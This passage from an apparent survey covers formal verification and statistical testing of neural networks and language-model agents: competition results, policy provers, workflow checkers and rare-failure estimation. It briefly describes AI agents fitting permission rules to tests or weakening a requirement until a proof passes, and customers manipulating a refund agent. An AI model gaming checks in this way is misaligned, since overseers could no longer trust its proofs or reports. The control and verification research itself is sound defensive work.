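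For images, checkers therefore usually split on neurons, with one case where a ReLU is on and one where it is off. Branch and bound repeatedly bounds the output, drops every case that the bounds settle, and splits the others. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a standard solver can settle the case exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. But 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most cases early. The problem is NP-hard, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason why tools for large networks are usually sound but not complete.

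### What the tools can settle

Neural network verification has a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 24 main sets of problems, up from 16 in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

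| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance problems date from 2017, when some took days to solve and attempts at others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a time limit of under two minutes each, and many of the problems take about two seconds.

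A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In some of the VGG-16 problems only one pixel may change, while in the transformer problems every colour value may change by 1/255. The transformer set also excludes problems that a basic method could solve and nearly all those with known counterexamples, so it can hardly reveal when a tool claims a false proof. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems. I would give that little weight, since the runner-up managed 123 and ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers on other sets.

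Wrong answers are common enough to matter. In the competition, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems settled, had none, although its two developers had Claude Code write it over two months. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

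Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many tools model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, so a network with a proven output limit of 0.5 might output 0.50000003. Leaving some margin between the proven limit and the required one reduces this risk.

Most of the image problems test robustness, which means the label stays the same under small changes. This is a weak requirement, since a network that labels every picture "cat" meets it. The changes can also be tiny, such as a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre in one set of problems. Robustness to larger changes reduces accuracy, even in networks trained to make proofs easier. One such network labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly and provably keeps the right label on 66.0% when colour values may change by 2/255. For a network of the same design and changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2%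 and 35.5%.

### Many decisions in a row

An agent's network makes a decision, the surroundings change, and the network decides again. A verification tool has to carry its bounds through each repetition of this loop, and any looseness in them can grow.

Suppose a cart starts up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and at each step its network moves it back by half the distance. After ten steps, it is less than a millimetre from the centre. Interval arithmetic adds an offset between −1 and 1 to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends almost 58 metres to either side. Linear bounds are exact here because this network is linear. With a realistic network, they are somewhat loose too, and the excess carries over from each step to the next.

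This is why the networks in closed-loop tests are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 standard problems. In one, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow down. It makes ten decisions a second, so a checker has to follow 50 decisions. In another, a vehicle has to reach a target within ten seconds from a starting square only 0.05 units wide.

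A third problem adds a human pilot. Once a second, neural networks advise the pilot to climb, descend or carry on. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose any of three accelerations. Ten such choices in a row give 59,049 paths, and for each path the checker has to cover a whole region of starting positions.

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, studies systems in which a ReLU network acts and the environment can respond in several ways. It proves that even reachability (whether the system can ever get into a given state) is undecidable. Intuitively, a single real number can have unlimited digits, so it can store a Turing machine's tape, and ReLU arithmetic can update that tape.

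A limit on the number of steps makes the problem decidable. For a version of CTL with such limits, Akintunde and colleagues show that checking is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, a class whose hardest problems take doubly exponential time with known methods. They translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for each neuron that indicates whether it is on. Like bounded model checking, this is most useful for finding bugs that appear after a few steps.

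### Several agents, with memory

Kouvaros describes an extension to several agents that each perceive through neural networks and act by explicit rules. The formulas can then describe strategies, such as whether a group can reach a safe arrangement within a given number of steps. The bounded problem is again in coNEXPTIME. His group's tool for single networks, VENUS, went from handling a few thousand neurons to handling millions in four years, and it has checked landing-assistance networks developed by Boeing. However, he says that scale is an even bigger obstacle once networks act in a loop.

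Memory makes the loop harder to check. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one decision to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gave the first sound method for checking such an agent without a step limit. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended this to several agents that see only part of the environment, and to any LTL formula about the environment.

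They prove that bounded formulas are decidable and that unbounded ones are undecidable in general. The usual way to prove an unbounded safety property is to find an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. For the cart, "within 1 metre of the centre" is an invariant, because one step takes every such offset to within half a metre. Checking a single step therefore proves that the cart always stays within 1 metre, however long it drives. Plain intervals would not give this proof, because they put the cart up to 1.5 metres away after the first step.

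For bounded formulas, Hosseini and colleagues use quickly computed bounds where these are tight enough and an exact integer program elsewhere. In tests on standard reinforcement-learning environments, their method was faster than the previous best on every problem they compared, by up to ten times. The method requires a piecewise-linear environment, so nonlinear dynamics must be approximated, and the proof depends on that approximation.

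If the agent has a camera, the checker also needs a description of what the camera will see. One of the competition's problem sets, about an aircraft steering along a taxiway, provides this with a second network, which generates the camera picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other visual conditions. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and these may not include some real conditions, such as a wet taxiway at dusk.

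### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than ordinary ReLU networks because they multiply uncertain numbers by each other many times in every layer. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the product qk is at most q and at most k. Both are valid linear upper bounds, but at q = k = 0.5 they give 0.5, while the true product is 0.25.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, say that transformer verification is still at "a very early stage". The earlier method they improve on has two bounds available but always uses the same one. They write the smaller of the two as a formula with a ReLU, so that existing techniques for ReLU can tighten it. They tested their method on 1,400 problems and got tighter bounds on most of them. The networks classified text as positive or negative, and the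 largest was TinyBERT, which is very small by current standards. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also use adjustable bounds and give up completeness in order to scale.

The largest attempt here is on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. The certificates depend on a safety multiplier, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate unsound results, reducing the share certified from 54% to 40%. If testing is the only reason for choosing 2, the certificates are good evidence of robustness but not a proof.

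One practical limit is memory on the graphics processor, because standard tools have to fit the weights and bounds on a single processor, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026). Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts methods from AI training to spread them over several processors. Other researchers change the object they check. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces a transformer's blocks one at a time with simpler stand-ins and certifies how closely these match the originals on a set of prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses formal language theory to look for correspondences between transformers and automata.

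### No formula for "harmless"

Deciding what to prove is a separate problem, which more computing power would not solve. The usual input region for text is a small ball around the numbers that represent each word. Nearly all points in the ball correspond to no word, and a rephrased request may land far outside it. Checking every possible prompt instead is infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

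The allowed set is even harder to define. The output "Refund £50 to Bob" is right if Bob returned a kettle but wrong if he is pretending to be Ann. The text is identical, so no list of permitted texts can separate the two cases. Nobody knows how to describe "all requests from impostors" as a region of numerical inputs either.

A second network could score each output for harm, and a checker could then try to prove that the score stays low. But the proof would count a harmful output as harmless if the second network mistakenly gave it a low score. Some narrower requirements can be stated exactly, such as "never output this account number". Ordinary software can check each output for that with almost no computation, so a proof about the whole language model would add little.

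### Small parts worth certifying

The sentence classifiers in the competition recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Their developers suggest a more modest use for verified classifiers, as filters that screen what reaches a larger language model.

The input regions came from variants of each sentence, some with typing errors and some rephrased by a language model. A separate network turned every variant into 30 numbers, and the region was the smallest box containing the results. The classifier has to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems. They proved that the classifier meets this requirement in 418 of them, and in the other 662 they found a point in the box that it gets wrong.

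Such a point may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 failures don't show that users could fool the filter that often. The 418 proofs may not cover every rephrasing, because one that nobody generated could fall outside the box. The network that produces the 30 numbers is also unverified.

Certification is more convincing when the inputs are physical quantities. A checker can completely cover the input region described by "another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching", and an aviation expert can judge the output set described by "don't advise clear of conflict". A small network like this could overrule a language model that plans the route, much as the verified agent can stop the inspection robot.

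## Proving properties of the plans, permissions and software around a language model

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software has to act on that text to issue a refund or delete a file, and this software is often short and explicit enough to verify. A verifier can assume that the language model may output any text, and then prove what the software will do in every case. AJPF does much the same with a BDI agent's sensors when it tries every combination of percepts.

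### Assuming the worst about the language model

Suppose the software around the customer-service agent accepts three actions: verify a customer, refund a customer, and reply. It keeps a list of customers whose identity it has checked, and it pays a refund only if the customer is on the list and the amount is at most £100. The requirement is that every refund so far went to a customer on the list and was at most £100.

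Before the first action there are no refunds, so the requirement holds. Now suppose it holds after some number of actions, and consider the next one:

- Verify: the software may add a name to the list, but it pays nothing.
- Reply: the software sends some text and pays nothing.
- Refund: if the customer and the amount pass the check, the new payment meets the requirement. If they don't, the software pays nothing.

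The requirement still holds in all three cases, so it holds after any number of actions in any order. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so a customer who persuades the model to request a £5,000 refund still won't get one.

But a hundred refunds of £100 to the same verified customer also meet the requirement, and they add up to £10,000. To prevent this, the requirement has to cover totals too, and the software has to keep a running total for each customer and check that total plus the new amount.

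*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this reasoning to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building language-model agents. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declares the language model as a procedure with no body, so the proof must cover any action of the declared type that the procedure might return. The proof relates a simple state machine, which describes the permitted effects, to a detailed one that works like the framework's code. Every step of the detailed machine must match a step of the simple one with the same action and a corresponding effect, so the detailed machine always obeys the policy if the simple one does.

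Moon and Varshney know of no earlier proof of such a result for an agent framework. Dafny compiles the verified version into Python, so strictly speaking the guarantee covers that version, not the existing PocketFlow code.

The guarantee also assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified interface. A bug in Python or the operating system could let a program bypass it. Moon and Varshney cite a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw that had existed for nearly a decade. They recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access.

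The choice of which actions to allow matters at least as much as the proof. If the language model were allowed to "run this command on the server", it could do almost anything through a fully verified interface. Even the reply action is risky, because the text could contain Ann's home address. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their method because both depend on what the text means.

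### Comparing two permission rules

The refund check above fits on one line, but real permission rules are longer and change often. Suppose the old rule allows refunds of up to £100 for verified customers. Somebody proposes a new rule that allows up to £200 if the customer is verified or the order is over 30 days old. With v for "the customer is verified", a for the amount and d for the order's age in days, the rules are:

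- Old: v ∧ a ≤ 100
- New: (v ∨ d > 30) ∧ a ≤ 200

The reviewer wants to know whether the new rule allows anything that the old one forbids. A satisfiability (SAT) solver answers such questions for formulas made of true-or-false variables, by either finding values that make the formula true or proving that there are none. Fifty variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to try one by one, so the solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It records which choices caused the contradiction so that it never repeats that combination.

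An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") extends this to numbers, text and lists. It first treats a statement such as a ≤ 100 as a plain true-or-false variable and lets the SAT part propose a combination. A separate arithmetic part then checks whether any actual numbers fit. For the refund rules, the formula is "new and not old":

(v ∨ d > 30) ∧ a ≤ 200 ∧ (¬v ∨ a > 100)

Suppose the solver tries setting v to false. The last bracket is then true, and the first bracket requires d > 30. The arithmetic part of the solver must find a number of days above 30 and an amount of at most 200, such as 40 and 50. Those values give the counterexample of an unverified customer who gets £50 back on a 40-day-old order.

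The solver could equally return a refund of −£50, since neither rule requires the amount to be positive. Silly answers like this are useful because they reveal unwritten assumptions.

A reviewer can also ask the opposite question, whether the new rule forbids anything that the old one allowed:

v ∧ a ≤ 100 ∧ (¬(v ∨ d > 30) ∨ a > 200)

Here v must be true, so the last bracket holds only if a > 200. The SAT part sets both a ≤ 100 and a > 200 to true. The arithmetic part finds that no value of a satisfies both, and no other combination is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves that every refund allowed before is still allowed.

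A solver normally returns one counterexample rather than a full list, and it cannot determine whether that counterexample is a mistake or an intended change. If the manager only wanted to raise the limit for verified customers, the 40-day-old order reveals a mistake. A second query with v fixed as true would return something like £150 for a verified customer, which is the change the manager wanted.

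Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a tool that makes such comparisons for rules in CEL, a small expression language, using the SMT solver Z3. Google's concern is that AI agents now write and edit these rules, and that an agent may fit a rule to the existing tests while getting other cases wrong. In one example, an agent tidies up a rule that allows network ports 80 and 443 in production:

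```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

"And" takes precedence over "or", so the new version allows port 443 outside production as well, and the tool returns exactly that case.

Another example is a policy that decides which programs may run on a company's servers. The policy must reject any request that is neither approved nor made by an administrator. The tool finds a violation, because the policy's first line admits privileged programs to production without checking either condition. Deleting that line would fix the violation, but the requirement itself looks wrong. Its name refers to privileged programs in production, while its formula covers every request, so the policy would also have to reject an ordinary test program that met neither condition.

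Google promises that every violation the tool reports is real. When a possible violation depends on a custom function the tool can't interpret, the result is "inconclusive". For nested data, such as lists of lists, the user sets how deep the tool searches, so a pass presumably doesn't cover anything deeper.

### Permissions for agents

Cloud companies used these comparisons before they were applied to language-model agents. Amazon Web Services developed Zelkova, which *AutoCedar* (2026) cites as an example of SMT solving for cloud policies. A typical check is whether a storage policy lets anyone on the internet read a company's files. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents NVIDIA's policy prover, which uses the same approach for long-running agents whose permissions need to change as they work. Watson cites earlier proofs about Amazon's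 policies for servers, user accounts and storage, and argues that the usual review of permissions stops working at the scale of agents.

The prover is part of NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, software that runs agents in sandboxes and enforces the policy from outside the agent. *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a design note for an experimental version, describes the prover's central query. An operator approves a maximum policy in advance, and Z3 searches for an action that a proposed policy allows but the maximum doesn't. An action consists of a program, a host, a port, a network layer, a method (such as reading or writing) and a path. Suppose the maximum lets the refund agent read everything under /orders on the shop's server, and the agent asks for every path that starts with /o. Z3 could return /owners, which the maximum doesn't allow. If Z3 finds no such action, OpenShell could approve the request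 without waiting for a person.

A policy that allows nothing also passes this check. To catch that, the operator can add a minimum policy, such as allowing refunds of up to £50 for verified customers, and have the solver look for a request that the minimum policy allows but the proposed policy forbids. In *AutoCedar*, a language model writes policies with feedback from a verifier. The feedback similarly distinguishes between counterexamples that show the policy allows too much, allows too little, or breaks a whole workflow, because each problem needs a different repair. The system also links each check to a sentence in the organisation's original instructions, so that a reviewer can see where the check came from.

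No algorithm can compare arbitrary programs, so policy languages that allow policies to be compared leave out features such as loops. An algorithm can always determine whether one policy in Amazon's Cedar language allows more than another. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives this as a reason for adopting Cedar.

Cedar, however, evaluates each request separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which describes translating agents' instructions into Cedar, lists this as a limitation for tasks where the order of actions matters. Cedar can enforce "no refund before verification" only if other software records the verification and supplies it as a fact about the customer. Raman previews OpenShell policies about time, which would address the problem more directly.

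Some tools come with ready-made questions, such as the four in ShoreGuard's *policy prover*. One is whether an agent can send data to a destination that isn't on an approved list. Even when the solver correctly finds no such route, the agent may still leak data through an approved destination. For example, a programming agent usually needs access to a code-hosting site, where it could paste a customer list into a public bug report.

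### Checking a plan before the agent follows it

Permission rules cover one action at a time, so they can miss problems caused by the order of a plan's steps. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plans written in English into graphs of states and write an LTL formula for each plan's goal. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly.

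| Method | Correct verdicts | F1 | Output that NuSMV couldn't use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 95.9% | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.6% | 99.7% | – |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 52.1% | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.4% | 80.0% | – |

F1 combines the share of approved plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that the method approves. The scores leave out the unusable outputs. If those count as wrong, GPT-5 with NuSMV gets about 89% right.

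Adding a model checker made the verdicts worse with both language models, and GPT-5 took three times as long. This isn't very surprising, because a fixed list of steps has only one trace, which left NuSMV nothing to search, and the translation could introduce errors. Ramani and colleagues value the checker for its guarantee, but that guarantee applies to the graph GPT-5 wrote, and they found that some graphs passed without fully matching the plan.

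Their formula, which has the form F goal, may also be too weak, because the graph applies an action's effects only if the action's preconditions hold. In the plan "refund Ann, verify Ann, refund Ann", the first refund has no effect in the graph because Ann isn't verified yet. The later steps reach the goal, so the plan passes, but an agent that followed it would start by attempting a forbidden refund. Adding the formula G (refund → verified) would catch this. The weakness probably made little difference to the scores, since 99.4% of the plans that GPT-5 and NuSMV approved were valid.

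Plan checking makes more sense if people write the formal model of the actions once and the language model supplies only the list of steps. People can then check thousands of plans against the same formal model without translating anything for each one. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tested agents against a fixed formal model of this kind.

Solvers can also help check whether a language model's answer follows its instructions. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, have a language model split the instructions into separate constraints and write a formula that combines them. Suppose the instructions are to stay under 100 words, mention the order number, and apologise unless the customer caused the problem. The formula is:

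short ∧ number ∧ (apology ∨ customer_at_fault)

The language model writes small Python programs to check the length and the order number, and it judges the apology and the question of fault itself. Z3 then combines the four results. If a Python program still crashes after three repair attempts, the language model judges that constraint too.

Su and colleagues built a test set of 820 labelled examples and report that their system clearly outperforms a language model that judges the whole answer at once. The Z3 solver probably contributes little to this improvement, because evaluating the formula is trivial once each constraint is marked true or false. The improvement more likely comes from asking smaller questions and counting words with a program. A positive result doesn't prove that the answer meets the requirements, because the verdicts on tone and meaning can be wrong.

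### Checking the workflow

Many language-model agents run inside a workflow, fixed software that determines which steps, tools and approvals follow one another. A workflow is already a graph, so it doesn't need to be translated from English. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from programs written with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, four popular frameworks. As with the two carts, the language model's decisions become arrows in the graph, and the checker follows all of them.

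Some of the checks concern only the graph's shape. In one example, a workflow sorts emails into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. The developer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step, so those replies are never sent and no error message appears. The tool returns the path from the start to the dead end. Ordinary testing would find this only if somebody tried a normal email. Other checks look for loops with no exit and for tool steps that declare no tools.

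The tool checks rules about order by searching the workflow together with an automaton for the rule, much as an LTL checker does. A 12-step workflow and a two-state automaton have at most 24 combinations of step and state. The shape checks take about a tenth of a second on a 5,000-step workflow, which is far longer than any in the study.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural defects, and ten broke a rule requiring human approval. These figures don't measure how common such defects are, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately put defects in them. More usefully, the search found a missing review step that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed.

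The approval rule was also very weak. It required only that the workflow contain a human step somewhere, even on a branch that has nothing to do with the dangerous action. The tool has a stricter version, which removes all human steps from the graph and checks whether the dangerous action is still reachable. Suppose a refund workflow pays small refunds directly and sends large ones to a manager first. It passes the weak check, but the strict one finds this path:

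start → classify → small refund → pay

That may be what the company wants, but the checker can't determine this because the graph doesn't record amounts. A better design uses two payment tools, one with a limit of £100 in its code and one without a limit. The graph check can then prove that every path to the unlimited tool goes through the manager, and a proof like the one for the three actions can verify the limit in the other tool. If the language model classifies a £5,000 refund as small, the payment fails.

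In LangGraph workflows, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would miss a step called "manager_approval", and it would presumably count "humanize_reply", a step in which a language model makes the text friendlier, as approval. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for steps where the workflow pauses.

One of their rules shows how easily a formula goes wrong even in a simple language. The rule for approving new software is:

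```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

Read literally, this requires approval to come after deployment, so a workflow that releases the software and then asks permission satisfies it. A company normally wants ¬deploy W approve, which has the same form as the refund rule.

The proof also no longer applies if the workflow changes during a run. Some frameworks let a program add agents or steps while it is running, and the tool then has to check the new graph before the agent continues.

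### When language models write the proofs

A solver can check permissions and small graphs automatically. Proofs about larger programs need many intermediate steps, which specialists used to write by hand. Moon and Varshney cite the amount of this work as a reason formal verification has had limited use. Language models can now do much of it.

Nanjing University's *Recent Research Progress* (2026) reports that an agent wrote a complete 6,308-line safety proof for a protocol that MongoDB's engineers designed and deployed to let a group of database servers change its own membership. A proof checker verifies every line, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the agent. People still have to read the description of the protocol and the property that the agent proved. The proof covers only that description, and the program code that MongoDB's servers run could depart from it.

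The standard objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only its own formal model and specification. This applies to machine-written proofs too, as it did to the proof that missed the carts' doorway.

Automation can make part of the problem worse, because a language model that writes a specification from code may copy the code's mistakes. Suppose a programmer types a limit of £1,000 instead of £100. The specification will probably also contain £1,000, and the proof will succeed. Moon and Varshney's pipeline, which uses language models to write the specification, the formal model and the proof, has an "information barrier" intended to prevent such circular specifications. Further tests reject specifications that hold vacuously or can't distinguish good behaviour from bad. These precautions help against copying, but none would detect a wrong number in the company's written policy.

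Still, easier proofs change which projects are worth attempting. Rechecking the platooning agent after every edit would have been slow, but a team with a fast solver or a proof-writing agent can require a new proof each time. Google suggests adding this requirement to the automated tests that run before new code goes live. Developers also have more reason to give an agent a few narrow actions instead of a command line, because narrow actions make a useful proof possible.

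An agent that can edit both the rule and the requirement can weaken the requirement until the proof succeeds. Xavier and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker may change the workflow but not the checker or the system that runs it. The same precaution makes sense for a helpful agent that is trying to get a failing check to pass. In the OpenShell design, this means the agent may propose a new policy, but only the operator may change the maximum.

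## Estimating how often an agent fails by simulating it

The proof about the refund software holds whatever the language model writes, but it gives no idea how often the agent will turn away an honest customer or put Ann's address in a reply to Bob. To estimate such frequencies, testers run the agent many times in an artificial setting and count the failures, which statisticians call Monte Carlo estimation. A simulated test needs five things:

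| Ingredient | Two carts | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario distribution (which situations occur, and how often) | Both carts always start in WW | Customers and their requests, with impostors in 2% of chats |
| Environment | The corridor | A copy of the shop's database and payment system |
| Agent under test | Carts that each go with probability 0.002 per step | One version of the language model, its prompt and its tools |
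| Failure criterion | Both carts are in the corridor | A refund goes to an impostor |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 runs | 3,000 chats |

A simulated failure rate means little without the mix of customers used in the simulation. Suppose a refund agent fails only by paying impostors, and it pays one in ten of them. It will fail in 0.2% of chats if 2% of customers are impostors, but in 2% of chats if 20% are.

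### Checking a formula on each run

Statistical model checking samples traces from a simulator and checks a temporal formula on each one. The estimate is the share of traces that satisfy the formula. *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) uses formulas with time limits, so a finite trace is always enough to determine whether they hold. For the carts, the formula could be "no collision within 1,000 steps". Checking only 1,000 steps misses about 1.8% of the collisions, because both carts are still waiting at step 1,000 that often.

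The Hoeffding bound gives a number of independent runs that is sufficient for a chosen error and confidence. With k runs, the probability that the observed share of failures is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²). For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so state explosion doesn't increase the number of runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) advise against this bound in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* because it requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

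Neither is very useful for the carts, which collide with probability 1/999. With an error of 0.01, a tester who observes a collision rate of 0.1% can conclude only that the true rate is below 1.1%. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take 184 million runs under the Hoeffding bound.

### When no run fails

A tester who runs these carts 1,000 times has about a 37% chance of seeing no collision, since (998/999)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs at least 2,995 runs without a collision, because that is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a collision put the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence.

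The tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance. A test that allows one collision needs about 4,740 runs to support the same claim. Suppose the tester plans 2,995 runs, sees one collision and carries on to 4,740. The carts now have two chances to pass, and a pair with a collision rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 runs will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Some software has a similar flaw. Budde and colleagues looked at ten tools that keep sampling until they reach a requested precision, and by default only two used a method with a proven guarantee. Many textbook intervals estimate the uncertainty from the variation among the results. If a thousand runs contain no collision, the results don't vary, and the simplest such interval goes from 0 to 0. For the carts, this nominal 95% interval would therefore miss the true collision rate at least 37% of the time.

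Measuring a small failure rate takes far more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − P)/(Pn)), where P is the failure probability and n is the number of runs. With P = 1/999, reducing that error to 10% takes 99,800 runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability takes about 100 million.

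Needing so many runs is a serious problem for language-model agents, which are slow to simulate. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to a standard simulation of how neighbourhoods segregate. One agent out of roughly 320 asked the language model which of its neighbours were similar to it, while the others used an ordinary rule. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without the language model. At that speed, 2,995 consecutive runs would take about 15 days. The researchers found no change in the share of contented agents, but altering one agent in 320 could hardly have changed it much.

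Simulation can check looser requirements in a practical amount of time. Dantas and colleagues argue that requirements for language-model agents should state a probability, for example that the agent accesses data without authentication less than 1% of the time. Checking that requirement takes 299 runs without a violation, or about a day and a half at the same speed.

### Making rare failures common

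Importance sampling changes the simulation so that failures happen more often, then weights each failure to compensate. The weight is the run's probability in the original simulation divided by its probability in the changed one.

While both carts are waiting, at least one of them goes in 0.3996% of steps, and both go in 0.0004%. A tester can keep the first figure the same but make both carts go in half of those steps, which raises the second figure to 0.1998%. Each run that ends in a collision then counts as 0.0004/0.1998 = 2/999, and every other run counts as zero. About 50 of 100 runs end in a collision, giving an estimate of 50 × (2/999)/100 = 1/999. The number of collisions has a standard deviation of 5, so the relative error is 10%. Plain simulation needs 99,800 runs to reach the same relative error. This example makes the method look more useful than it is, because anyone who can calculate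 the weight 2/999 can calculate the answer without simulation.

A more obvious change is to raise each cart's probability of going from 0.002 to 0.5. Collisions now happen in a third of runs, but the estimator has infinite variance. The reason is that the changed simulation almost never produces long waits, which are normal in the original:

| Steps spent waiting before the collision | Probability in the changed simulation | Weight |
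|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.000016 |
| 1 | 6.25% | 0.000064 |
| 5 | 0.024% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.000024% | 16 |

Each extra step of waiting divides the probability by 4 and multiplies the weight by 0.998²/0.25 ≈ 3.984. Their product shrinks slowly, and the products add up to exactly 1/999, so the estimate is right on average. But the variance depends on the squared weight, which grows by a factor of 15.87 per step. Even with the probability divided by 4, each term in the sum is 3.97 times the previous one, so the variance is infinite.

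In practice, a thousand runs will rarely include a wait of seven steps or more. They will typically give an estimate of around 2 in 100,000, which is about fifty times too low. The standard error from those runs will also be tiny, so the tester gets no warning. For these carts, the variance is finite only if each cart's new probability of going stays below 0.003996, about twice the original.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the usual condition for importance sampling, which is that the changed simulation can produce every failure. The bad version meets this condition, so the condition guarantees that estimates are correct on average, but not that any one estimate is usable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating how often a language model produces harmful text. If the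 altered sampling rarely produces some kind of harmful text that the original is fairly likely to produce, a few very large weights can ruin the estimate.

Splitting is another way to estimate a small rate. It breaks a rare event into stages that are each less rare, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) does for network failures. Suppose one aircraft encounter in ten gets to within a kilometre, one in ten of those gets to within 300 metres, and one in ten of those becomes a near-collision. The tester estimates the probability of each stage separately, starting each later stage from saved situations that reached the previous one. If the errors in the three stages are independent, getting the error down to 10% takes 2,700 short runs per stage, compared with about 100,000 full runs without splitting. Splitting can't help with the carts, because they go from waiting to colliding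 in a single step.

### Searching for a failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes between three goals, which are finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search can achieve either of the first two without estimating how often the agent fails.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A learning algorithm controls the random events in the simulation, such as gusts of wind or other people's manoeuvres. It gets a reward for causing a failure, a penalty that grows with its distance from a failure if it doesn't cause one, and a further reward for using probable events. Without the reward for probable events, it could make another car swerve into the agent at the last moment, and we would learn little about the agent from that.

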